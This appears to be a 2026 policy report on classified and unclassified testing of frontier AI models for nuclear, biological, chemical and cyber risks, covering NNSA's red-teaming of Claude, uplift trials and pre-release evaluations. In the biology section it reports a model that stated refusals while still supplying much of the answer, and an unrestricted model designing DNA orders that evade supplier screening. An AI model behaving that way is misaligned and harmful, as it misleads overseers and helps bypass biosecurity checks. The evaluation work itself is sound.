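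The director of a testing centre sees the unreleased models of competing companies, so it is fair to worry that a former employee of one of them might favour his old colleagues. Governments normally handle this by making officials sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer. Burns had already given up his shares. If that isn't enough, the centre will struggle to hire anyone who has built a frontier model, because only a few companies build them.

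Security clearance is fairer than White House vetting in one respect: it has published criteria, and rejected applicants usually get reasons and an appeal. An appointee whom the White House doesn't trust has none of these, and a researcher can't prepare for an objection that depends on which company the administration is in a dispute with.

Fall resigned in July, and Axios reported that Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, would be acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent replacement within weeks. It still hadn't done so by November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A team that depends on the centre to find it a classified host has faced several changes of leadership there in a single year.

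### Ways to start sooner

The cheapest option is for a company to have one cleared employee act as a liaison, who attends the classified meetings and tells the others what they may know. This works when the answer is simple, such as which of two safeguards performed better, but it works badly when the others need to understand why, because the liaison may not be free to explain and they can't check her judgement. Her choice of what to work on next may also reveal something classified, and if she leaves, the company has to start again. Having at least two liaisons would be better.

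An interim clearance gives an applicant access to classified information before the full investigation ends, if the early checks find no problems. But an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data, and officials can withdraw any interim clearance if they later find a problem. A preliminary determination, which is easily confused with an interim clearance, lets someone start a job before vetting is complete. According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80% of workers start that way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. These workers may still have to spend months on the unclassified parts of the job.

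The team can also ask the government for an unclassified version of the problem. Laboratory staff could describe a proxy task in ordinary engineering, which anyone could work on without seeing a weapon design. But only cleared people can judge how closely the proxy matches the real problem. If the difficult part is secret, the public version may leave out what the outsiders were supposed to solve.

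The best way to deal with the delay is to clear people before an urgent project exists, but companies may not obtain clearances for staff who have no present need for them. This restriction is sensible, since every additional cleared person is another possible leak. Companies can still clear AI researchers early, within the rules, by putting them on smaller classified projects first. According to the council's figures, moving a cleared worker between organisations inside the Defense Department takes up to two days, although a move to another department or into a compartmented programme may be slower.

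A government agency can keep outside specialists cleared more easily than a company can, because it can create work that requires clearance. It could pay twenty or thirty specialists to spend a few days a year on routine classified tests, which would keep their clearances active and give them practice with the equipment. If a model then raised concerns, the agency could call them in that week. The arrangement would cost money even in years when no such model appeared, and it would not help foreign researchers whom the law excludes.

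## Testing what models know about nuclear weapons

The best-documented classified test of a commercial AI model is the one NNSA ran on Anthropic's Claude, although neither side has published the questions, the scores or the procedure. But they have described the resulting safeguard, a classifier for nuclear conversations, in enough detail for outsiders to follow the project from start to finish and check some of the numbers.

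NNSA's specialists began questioning Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic's February 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates the formal partnership to February 2024, so setting up the test probably took about two months. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. It told Axios that it believed no frontier model had run in a Top Secret environment before. The pilot was due to last until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

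Anthropic had already released both models to the public, so a bad result could not have stopped their release. It could still help improve safeguards, and what NNSA learned led to the classifier.

### What happens inside the secure system

The details of NNSA's method are secret, but anyone designing a test of this kind has to solve the same practical problems in roughly the same order.

Someone first has to copy the model's weights and the software that runs them onto computers with no internet connection. The developer can then no longer watch the copy or switch it off. Staff can check that the copy is intact by comparing its cryptographic fingerprint with the developer's. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the file, and it changes if any weight changes.

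The fingerprint also lets testers confirm that they are using the same version of the weights. On an isolated system, the rest of the setup stays the same until someone deliberately changes it, so a tester in March can repeat a test that a colleague ran in January.

Before asking classified questions, the team should give the isolated copy of the model an unclassified exam and compare its score with the one the developer got from the model on the same exam. If the model gets 80% at the company and 65% in the secure room, the installation is probably at fault. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its biology tests of Opus 4.6. Its human red-teamers worked with an early snapshot of the model, and the company used automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released version.

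The weapons experts who question the model know what a dangerous answer would look like, but they may have little practice at getting a language model to give one. Most people with that practice work at AI companies and have no clearance. The company's staff can help by training the experts on a harmless engineering problem, in an ordinary office, before the classified work begins.

Graders have to decide whether a reply is correct, whether it goes beyond what is already public, and who could use it, since a physics student and a government weapons programme would benefit from different answers. The grades have to stay secret even if the model worked out its answer from public text, because anyone who saw them would learn which answers a weapons designer had judged correct.

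Finally, a reviewer trained in classification checks everything the team wants to take out of the secure setting. An overall level of concern is easier to release than a score for each topic, which might reveal which topics involve secrets. According to the system card, NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic. This protects the secrets but makes it harder for engineers to fix weaknesses, because someone has to tell them roughly what each weakness is.

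### Why an isolated model may look weaker than it is

Anthropic's biology tests show what testers do when they can work without restrictions. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots, including versions that don't refuse requests. It gave the models search and specialised tools, usually let them reason at length, and rewrote its prompts after studying their failures. It reported the highest score any version achieved. How much of this NNSA could do isn't public, but isolation makes most of it harder.

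The model in the secure room may be out of date, because each new version needs another transfer and another round of checks. It can't look anything up without a web connection, and the team may not have approval for a scaffold, the software that lets it run calculations or work through a long task. The scaffold can affect results a lot. In one programming test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run up to 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold and 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard one. A tester with only the standard scaffold would have reported less than half of the speedup the model could achieve.

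Limited computing power restricts how often testers can ask the same question. Suppose a model gives a correct and dangerous answer once in 50 attempts on average. A tester who asks once has a 2% chance of seeing it. Asking 50 times raises the chance to about 64%, and asking 150 times raises it to about 95%.

Some government networks are short of computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing a *New York Times* report from May 2026, says that intelligence agencies don't have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. The White House had approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress still had to agree. NNSA may be better off because it has bought supercomputers for decades to simulate nuclear explosions, but a safety test would have to compete with the weapons programme for time on them.

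Ordinary mistakes are also harder to catch. When Anthropic had Claude compare results across its tests of AI research skills, it found grading failures and submission format problems that could have affected scores. A small cleared team might miss such problems.

Testing an old version of a model, leaving out tools and making too few attempts all make the model look safer than it is. A high score on an isolated test is therefore fairly convincing evidence that a model has dangerous knowledge, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't unless the testers also report how hard they tried to draw that knowledge out.

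### A list that Anthropic could use

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.

A filter has to detect worrying questions, but it doesn't need the answers to them. In an invented example, a user asks how to machine a restricted material and then how to keep the purchase off customs records. This looks suspicious even to someone who knows nothing about bombs, so an engineer can build a filter for that pattern without learning any weapon secrets.

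Some of the best warning signs may be secret. If NNSA had to leave them off the list, the classifier will be weakest on the questions that worry weapons designers most. Outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, NNSA left out, and Anthropic may not know either.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

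### What the classifier's scores mean

Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. The other 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier missed, according to a correction to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, which originally described them as harmless conversations it had flagged. Overall, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Anthropic mentions "hundreds" of prompts, while FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

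Anthropic did not publish the mix of harmful and benign prompts, but simple arithmetic recovers it. Because there were no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and got 3.8% of all prompts wrong. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. A set of 300 would have contained about 219 harmful prompts and only about 81 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed around 11 of the harmful ones.

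The classifier made no errors on 81 prompts, but it could still wrongly flag up to about 3.7% of benign conversations. This estimate uses a statistical rule of thumb that if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The real set was slightly larger than 300, but that hardly changes the answer.

A false-alarm rate of 3.7% would be a serious problem because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear topics is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that users have 100,000 innocent nuclear conversations and 10 harmful ones. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones, but it could also flag 3,700 innocent ones. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, it would flag only 100 innocent ones. Anthropic's test can't distinguish between these two rates. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000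 benign prompts without a single false alarm.

Overall accuracy, the figure Anthropic chose for its short announcement, is the least useful of the three because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. In the invented example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

The results also call for caution because Anthropic generated the prompts from a smaller number of examples. Many of them probably resemble each other, and 81 similar prompts provide less evidence than 81 unrelated ones. Axios also reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether any of the same prompts were used for both, but if they were, the scores overstate the classifier's accuracy.

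When Anthropic deployed the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it raised false alarms on some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons back in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless because it had more context. Reviewing flagged conversations together is a sensible way to handle a filter that flags too much, but Anthropic did not publish the number of false alarms, so their rate is unknown.

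Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier caught these prompts. This was a fairer test than the synthetic prompts because nobody had written the questions with the classifier in mind. But unlike someone working for a weapons programme, a red-teamer has no need to hide what a prompt is about.

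### Whether a chatbot could help build a bomb

One objection to this testing is that information is not the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. A builder also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which normally takes a large industrial plant to produce, skilled people to shape it, and equipment that governments watch closely. Design knowledge may have long been the easier part. In the 1960s, in what was later known as the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design within about three years. If they could do that from public sources, a chatbot that explains the same physics removes only a small obstacle.

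This is a good reason to expect little uplift for amateurs, but it is less reassuring about governments. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's higher danger threshold concerns substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs", such as speeding up work they already do. A state that has the material and the engineers could save time by using a model for calculations or troubleshooting. Some nuclear threats don't involve a bomb design. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* mentions attacks on sites that process radioactive material. A radiological device, which spreads such material without a nuclear explosion, is much simpler than a bomb.

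Heidy Khlaaf argues that a model with no nuclear secrets in its training data has none to reveal. If she is right, NNSA's red-teamers would find nothing important, and that result would not show that the safeguard works. But only someone who knows the right answer can check whether a model has pieced a secret together from public facts, as Howard Morland did. This is a reason to run the tests even if they will probably find nothing important.

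Critics also object that outsiders can't judge findings they never see, and on this point they have the better case. Anthropic runs no nuclear tests itself and does not publish NNSA's results, so readers of its system card have to trust Anthropic, which is relying on a summary from NNSA. The card's section on nuclear risk gives no test dates, model versions or level of risk. Its section on biology, by contrast, has many pages of scores and thresholds, and includes a trial in which participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than others had done with the previous model.

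Anthropic has a good reason not to publish a list of Claude's nuclear weaknesses, which would help people trying to build a weapon. The testers work for an agency that doesn't profit from Claude's sales, so they are more independent than Anthropic's own staff, but that doesn't show that their test was thorough. NNSA and Anthropic could at least publish which versions the experts tested, when, for how many hours and with what tools, since those details seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

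### Where the work stands

Anthropic wanted other developers to copy the project, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily implement the classifier. As of late 2026, no other developer appears to have announced doing so. Others could have adopted it without an announcement, since Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose nuclear group releases material only after expert review. The group is working on shared threat models, tests and safeguards, but its web page links to only one news item, the Axios article about Anthropic's classifier.

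Amazon instead hired a contractor, Nemesys Insights, according to its technical report *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). The contractor's experts first used red-teaming to explore how people outside government might acquire or use illicit radioactive or nuclear material, then ran set prompts and uplift studies. This approach addresses the objection about materials more directly than questions on weapon design would. A private contractor can also do much of this work without access to weapon secrets, but without them it can't judge how close a model's answers come to a real design.

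NNSA officially leads US testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's undated web page *AI*. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, an NNSA spokesperson called it the first cloud with agency-wide approval for this type of data. The system is meant to support the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in scientific research. It would also suit safety tests, because testers could keep a commercial model and the weapons data it must not reveal on the same system.

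NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, acknowledged at the time that the government can no longer set the pace in AI and can't keep up if it takes five to seven years to buy something. The classifier was quicker, taking about 16 months from the first red-teaming to the announcement in August 2025. That was still slow compared with the pace of model releases, since Anthropic had replaced both model versions in the pilot by then.

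It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude. The February 2026 system card describes the partnership as continuing, but it came out before the Energy Department's contract review that Salem reported. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency, which is separate from NNSA, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A copy already on an isolated system doesn't depend on the developer's servers, so NNSA could keep testing it for as long as the contract allows. But without new versions from Anthropic, NNSA's experts would be testing a model that fewer and fewer people use.

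## Measuring biological and chemical uplift with harmless stand-ins

Researchers who test AI models for nuclear risks need classified knowledge to grade the replies, but those who test for biological and chemical risks can often use a harmless proxy task. For example, to learn whether a chatbot could help an amateur produce a pathogen, they can ask the amateur to produce a harmless virus with its help. They can then publish nearly everything, and other groups can repeat the experiment.

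Researchers who use harmless stand-ins never observe the dangerous task. They have to argue that people would perform equally well on both tasks, and there is little evidence on whether that is true.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced the first plan to test this in a working laboratory. OpenAI (2024) said that experts and novices would carry out standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images. Someone who got stuck could point a camera at the bench and ask what was wrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) noted that earlier tests had found a mild uplift from GPT-4, but only on written tasks. The laboratory's new AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group, set up to study the dangers of AI tools and help people use them securely, was to lead the work.

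The eventual experiment was smaller and simpler. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had no experience of laboratory biology. The pilot had no expert group, and the researchers had dropped voice and video. In early trials, volunteers found the talking version distracting and went back to reading text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. In the final version, participants consulted OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, by typing.

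All ten participants had the internet, and five also had o1. Each had to put a ready-made piece of DNA into a common laboratory bacterium and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

Three people with o1 and one without it finished on the first attempt. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. Mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, then confirmed proinsulin in samples from only three people with o1 and two without. Because the researchers had defined success as detecting proinsulin, three against two is the fairest summary, although they emphasise four against three.

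Either way, the difference is one person. If o1 had no effect and five of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, a random split would still put three or more of those five in the o1 group half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small for statistically significant results. They call the results consistent with uplift, but the results are just as consistent with no uplift. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

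Los Alamos National Laboratory had been less cautious a few months earlier, in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). It said the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills but did not mention that there were ten participants.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. Some participants lost time reading o1's long, overly detailed answers. The imaginary red buttons suggested that novices depend heavily on instructions for particular machines, so a developer might limit misuse by having its model refuse to give those instructions. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like this should concentrate on how AI helps and shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Concentrating on how AI helps is good advice, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly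 how much it helps, and a study of ten people can't measure that.

### A larger trial with a harmless virus

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran a trial with 15 times as many people, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

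Participants got a list of goals, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they didn't need, but nobody taught them any biology. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that models how someone would build a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Scientists use the virus chosen for the study in gene therapy. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that it is generally simpler to build than influenza and can't replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

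Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. On the separate tasks, the AI group did better at cell culture (69% versus 55%) and virus production (18% versus 12%), and slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% versus 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, but not much evidence either way about a moderate one.

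Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. This result should be treated as promising but tentative, partly because they chose this analysis after finding that they had too little data for the planned one.

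Their other observations are consistent with this result. People with AI got further in almost every task, even when they didn't finish, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But those who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. People with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

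The task results also suggest that success was concentrated among a few people. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% did. These few people matter more for misuse risk than the average participant, and the trial was too small to show how AI affected their performance.

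The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies belong to, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the samples blind, so the funding is unlikely to have changed the result.

### Novices at a computer

A third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect on work that needs no laboratory. The AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with no scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each.

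Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and expert virologists without it 22.2%. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with them, so these results don't show that AI turns novices into experts. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the best model got 49.2% and novices using AI got 25.3%, so many participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. Some apparently did copy a good deal, since Zhang and colleagues found signs of AI-written text in many answers. To the extent that participants copied,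 their scores reflect the models' ability more than their own.

| Study | People | AI models | Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | o1 | Get bacteria to make proinsulin | 2 of 5 confirmed | 3 of 5 confirmed |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks | Three core steps in making a harmless virus | 6.6% | 5.2% |
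| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 | Questions and programming tasks | About 5% | Over 17% |

### Why the answers differ

The two larger studies used largely the same models, so differences between models can't explain the gap in their results. Chance could explain part of it, because the studies' ranges overlap slightly. The low end of the computer study's range is about 2.4 times the accuracy, just inside the top of Active Site's range for a typical task.

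A better explanation is that a model can finish a written task by itself but can't do laboratory work. A novice who pastes in a correct answer gets full marks without understanding it. In a laboratory, she has to notice that her cells look unhealthy, describe the problem well enough to get useful advice, and then carry out the advice herself. She may also fail to recognise a wrong answer. Benchmarks don't measure this difficulty because experts write the questions, in the technical language that gets the best answers from a model.

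In a long virology task in the computer study, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58.2%, compared with 53.4% for those with it. The researchers suspect that AI was most useful for searching the literature, which the paper made unnecessary. That is plausible, but they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

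The two results are compatible. AI probably gives a novice much better plans and answers but, so far, only somewhat better laboratory results. The laboratory result is more relevant to judging the risk from an untrained person working alone.

### Pre-release tests with private questions

Laboratory trials are too slow to guide most release decisions. The Los Alamos trial took 17 months from announcement to preprint. Developers therefore rely on held-out benchmarks, which are sets of private questions that an outside tester can run on a new model in a few days.

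SecureBio ran several such tests on OpenAI's models in 2026. In April it had access for a week to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5, with the filters that block hazardous biology conversations switched off. It used four sets of questions: the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a test of basic molecular biology, and World Class Bio, which covers things that only a handful of specialists know. The newer version beat the human experts on all four, although the experts usually answered only some of the questions.

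Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking to the models. They judged that the models would probably be of limited help to novices because they gave only general guidance on risky topics. Someone with experience could still learn something useful, such as which step was holding up a project. None of the three human studies tested experienced people.

With the filters off, the model still refused some requests on its own, and refusals made some of the scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the comparison, refused over 90% of the pathogen questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest. Scoring a model only on the questions it answers can be misleading, because those may be the easier ones. GPT-5.5 also sometimes refused but helped anyway. On one protein-design task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned points, because the safer alternative it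 offered contained much of the answer. Counting only refusals would have made the safeguard appear to work on that task.

For the next model, OpenAI also supplied a version trained not to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this version was better than any earlier model at designing DNA orders that get past suppliers' safety screening, though its method would be inconvenient in practice. The version meant for release refused the task, so only the unrestricted version showed what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards.

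The newest of these tests led to a fix before release. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused the DNA-screening task. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. The company released the model on 17 November, too soon for a slow laboratory trial to have caught the problem first.

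Private questions can also come from unpublished research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI got 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have memorised them, but each one stops being useful for the test once its owner publishes it.

### DualChem

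Chemistry has fewer public tests of this kind. One is DualChem, a set of 600 private questions that Scale AI developed under a research agreement with CAISI and released after the centre became CAISSI. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and the procedures for making them.

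DualChem uses realistic questions that are ambiguous because many chemical procedures can produce either a useful substance or a dangerous one. This makes it a good test of judgement as well as knowledge, unlike tests made up of openly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got roughly 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that it could be misused. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

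Scale's research lead said the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model. The published scores don't show this because they are for models working alone. A model that scores 67% may add little for someone with a good textbook, or a great deal for someone who would otherwise score 5%. Measuring the gain would require a trial with people, and Active Site mentions chemical synthesis as one skill that future trials could cover. Outsiders also can't check the private questions for mistakes, and Scale has a commercial interest in the benchmark's success because it hopes to build more benchmarks for the government.

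### How far the models have moved

The Los Alamos preprint came out in December 2025, when o1 was a year old. The models in the two larger studies were more than a year old by late 2026, and several generations have followed.

Test scores have risen since then, though unevenly. On World Class Bio, an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% about two months later. SecureBio later scored GPT-5.5 at about 59%, so part of that gain may come from changes in the setup. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5% on a test of ordinary drug chemistry that OpenAI designed. But SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores and no sudden jump.

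Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with novices and 2026 models. This is the biggest gap in the evidence. Higher test scores can't fill it, because the 2025 models already scored well and still made little difference in Active Site's laboratory trial. Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial.

Developers have begun testing whether models can do laboratory work without a person. In one test that Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. If real laboratory robots become easy to rent and direct, a novice's clumsiness will matter less, and results like Active Site's will be less reassuring.

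### From a safe task to a dangerous one

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest five requirements for a good proxy task. In order of importance, it should be safe even when it goes wrong, too hard for nearly everyone without AI, similar to what a real attacker would do, divisible into parts that people can attempt separately, and objectively scored.

The second requirement is hard to meet. The Los Alamos task was too easy. Three of the five people without AI finished it, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the measured uplift could not have exceeded a factor of 1.7. In the Active Site study, so many people in both groups failed that there was little to compare. Dividing a task into parts helps because researchers can see how far people got.

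It is even harder to know whether a proxy is similar enough to the real task. A harmless task usually has good instructional videos and helpful suppliers, so the internet group does better than it would on a dangerous task. AI might therefore add more when the task is dangerous. But the models learned from much the same public material, so their advice might also be worse there.

Developers can deliberately break the link between a model's performance on a harmless proxy task and its ability to help with dangerous work. If a company removes hazardous biology from a model's training data, the model may still be excellent at helping people make proinsulin but very poor at helping them make anything dangerous. Its proxy score would then exaggerate the danger.

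Proxies also leave steps out. Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately. Suppose each step of a project succeeds 80% of the time, and AI raises this to 90%. For a project with three steps, the chance of finishing rises from 51% to 73%, a factor of 1.4. With ten steps, it rises from 11% to 35%, a factor of more than three. A modest effect on a short proxy could therefore mean a larger one on a long project. This calculation assumes the steps are independent. Active Site's results suggest they aren't, so the true effect would probably be smaller.

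Failure on a harmless stand-in is easier to interpret than success. If most people can't make an easy, harmless virus in eight weeks with the best models available, they probably couldn't make a harder and more dangerous one in that time either. Success doesn't show that they could make the dangerous one. Even failure is limited evidence, because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model.

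A little public evidence suggests that harmless questions can stand in for hazardous ones. SecureBio's virology and pathogen tests cover similar skills, but only the pathogen test focuses on the most worrying viruses. In the computer study, AI multiplied novices' scores by about 5.4 on the virology test and about 4.0 on the pathogen test. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test and 64.7% on the pathogen test. If the safer test had exaggerated the models' abilities, they should have done worse on the pathogen questions. The comparison is rough because only the virology test includes images, and it doesn't cover laboratory work.

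### What a classified follow-up could add

A classified project could properly test whether harmless questions are good stand-ins for dangerous ones. Cleared experts could write, say, 100 pairs of questions, each pair testing the same skill on a harmless organism and a dangerous one. They would put all the questions to versions of the models that don't refuse, which CAISI's agreements with developers already provide for. If a model that answers a harmless question correctly usually answers the matching dangerous one correctly too, researchers doing unclassified work could rely more on harmless questions. The government could publish that finding and the harmless questions, and keep the rest secret.

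The experts would need to compare the questions pair by pair. Better models tend to score higher on everything, so overall scores on the two halves would rise together even if the questions had little in common.

Classified records could also show whether a proxy includes the right steps. The United States had a biological weapons programme until 1969, and its files probably record where trained staff failed. If no public trial covers the hardest step, a reassuring trial result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Officials could ask researchers to add a harmless version of that step, although the request might reveal why the step matters.

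Testers could also assess a model's practical advice without anyone making something dangerous. Vaccine and biodefence laboratories have records of experiments that failed for reasons they later discovered. A tester could give a model the record up to the failure and see whether it finds the cause. This resembles OpenAI's test with unpublished results, except that the records would stay in the secure environment.

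None of this would show what a novice could do with the advice. An ethical study can't ask untrained people to grow a dangerous virus, even in a government laboratory, so researchers will have to keep measuring this in trials with harmless viruses.

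## Testing cyber capability in a classified programme

A model can carry out a real attack on a practice network, so cyber tests don't need the harmless stand-ins that biology tests do. Testers still have to decide how much to publish, since a realistic test may show how an attack works or which systems are weak. In 2026 the US government set up a classified benchmark and reportedly told its civilian testers to stop publishing, while the UK AI Security Institute published its results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

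### Who does what under the order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had postponed an earlier version in May, hours before the planned announcement, saying he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release; the final order allows up to 30.

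Summaries of the order disagree about who leads. Breaking Defense (2026) and a law firm's briefing, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), both have the National Security Agency (NSA) running the benchmark. Another law firm's summary, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the job to three departments. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work like this:

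| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (through the head of its cyber agency, CISA) | White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, Commerce (through the director of NIST) |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, head of CISA, other Defense officials as appropriate |
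| Design the voluntary framework | The same three departments as for the benchmark | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Decide whether a particular model meets the threshold | "The Federal Government" | Not specified |
| Choose trusted partners | Developers and the government together | Not specified |

Both readings are partly right. Three departments build the benchmark, with the NSA acting for one of them, but the NSA director makes the most important decision, on the threshold of hacking ability at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not define the term in any other way.

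The order is less clear about who decides whether an individual model meets the threshold. The sentence that gives the NSA director the decision comes straight after the one about the threshold, so on a strict reading he decides only where the threshold is. Officials may well read it as letting him decide on each model too. The unpublished framework might settle the question.

CAISI's officials have the most practice at testing commercial models before release, but CAISI has a smaller role than that experience would suggest. The three departments must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, about the benchmark. However, the NSA director is not required to consult NIST or Commerce about the threshold.

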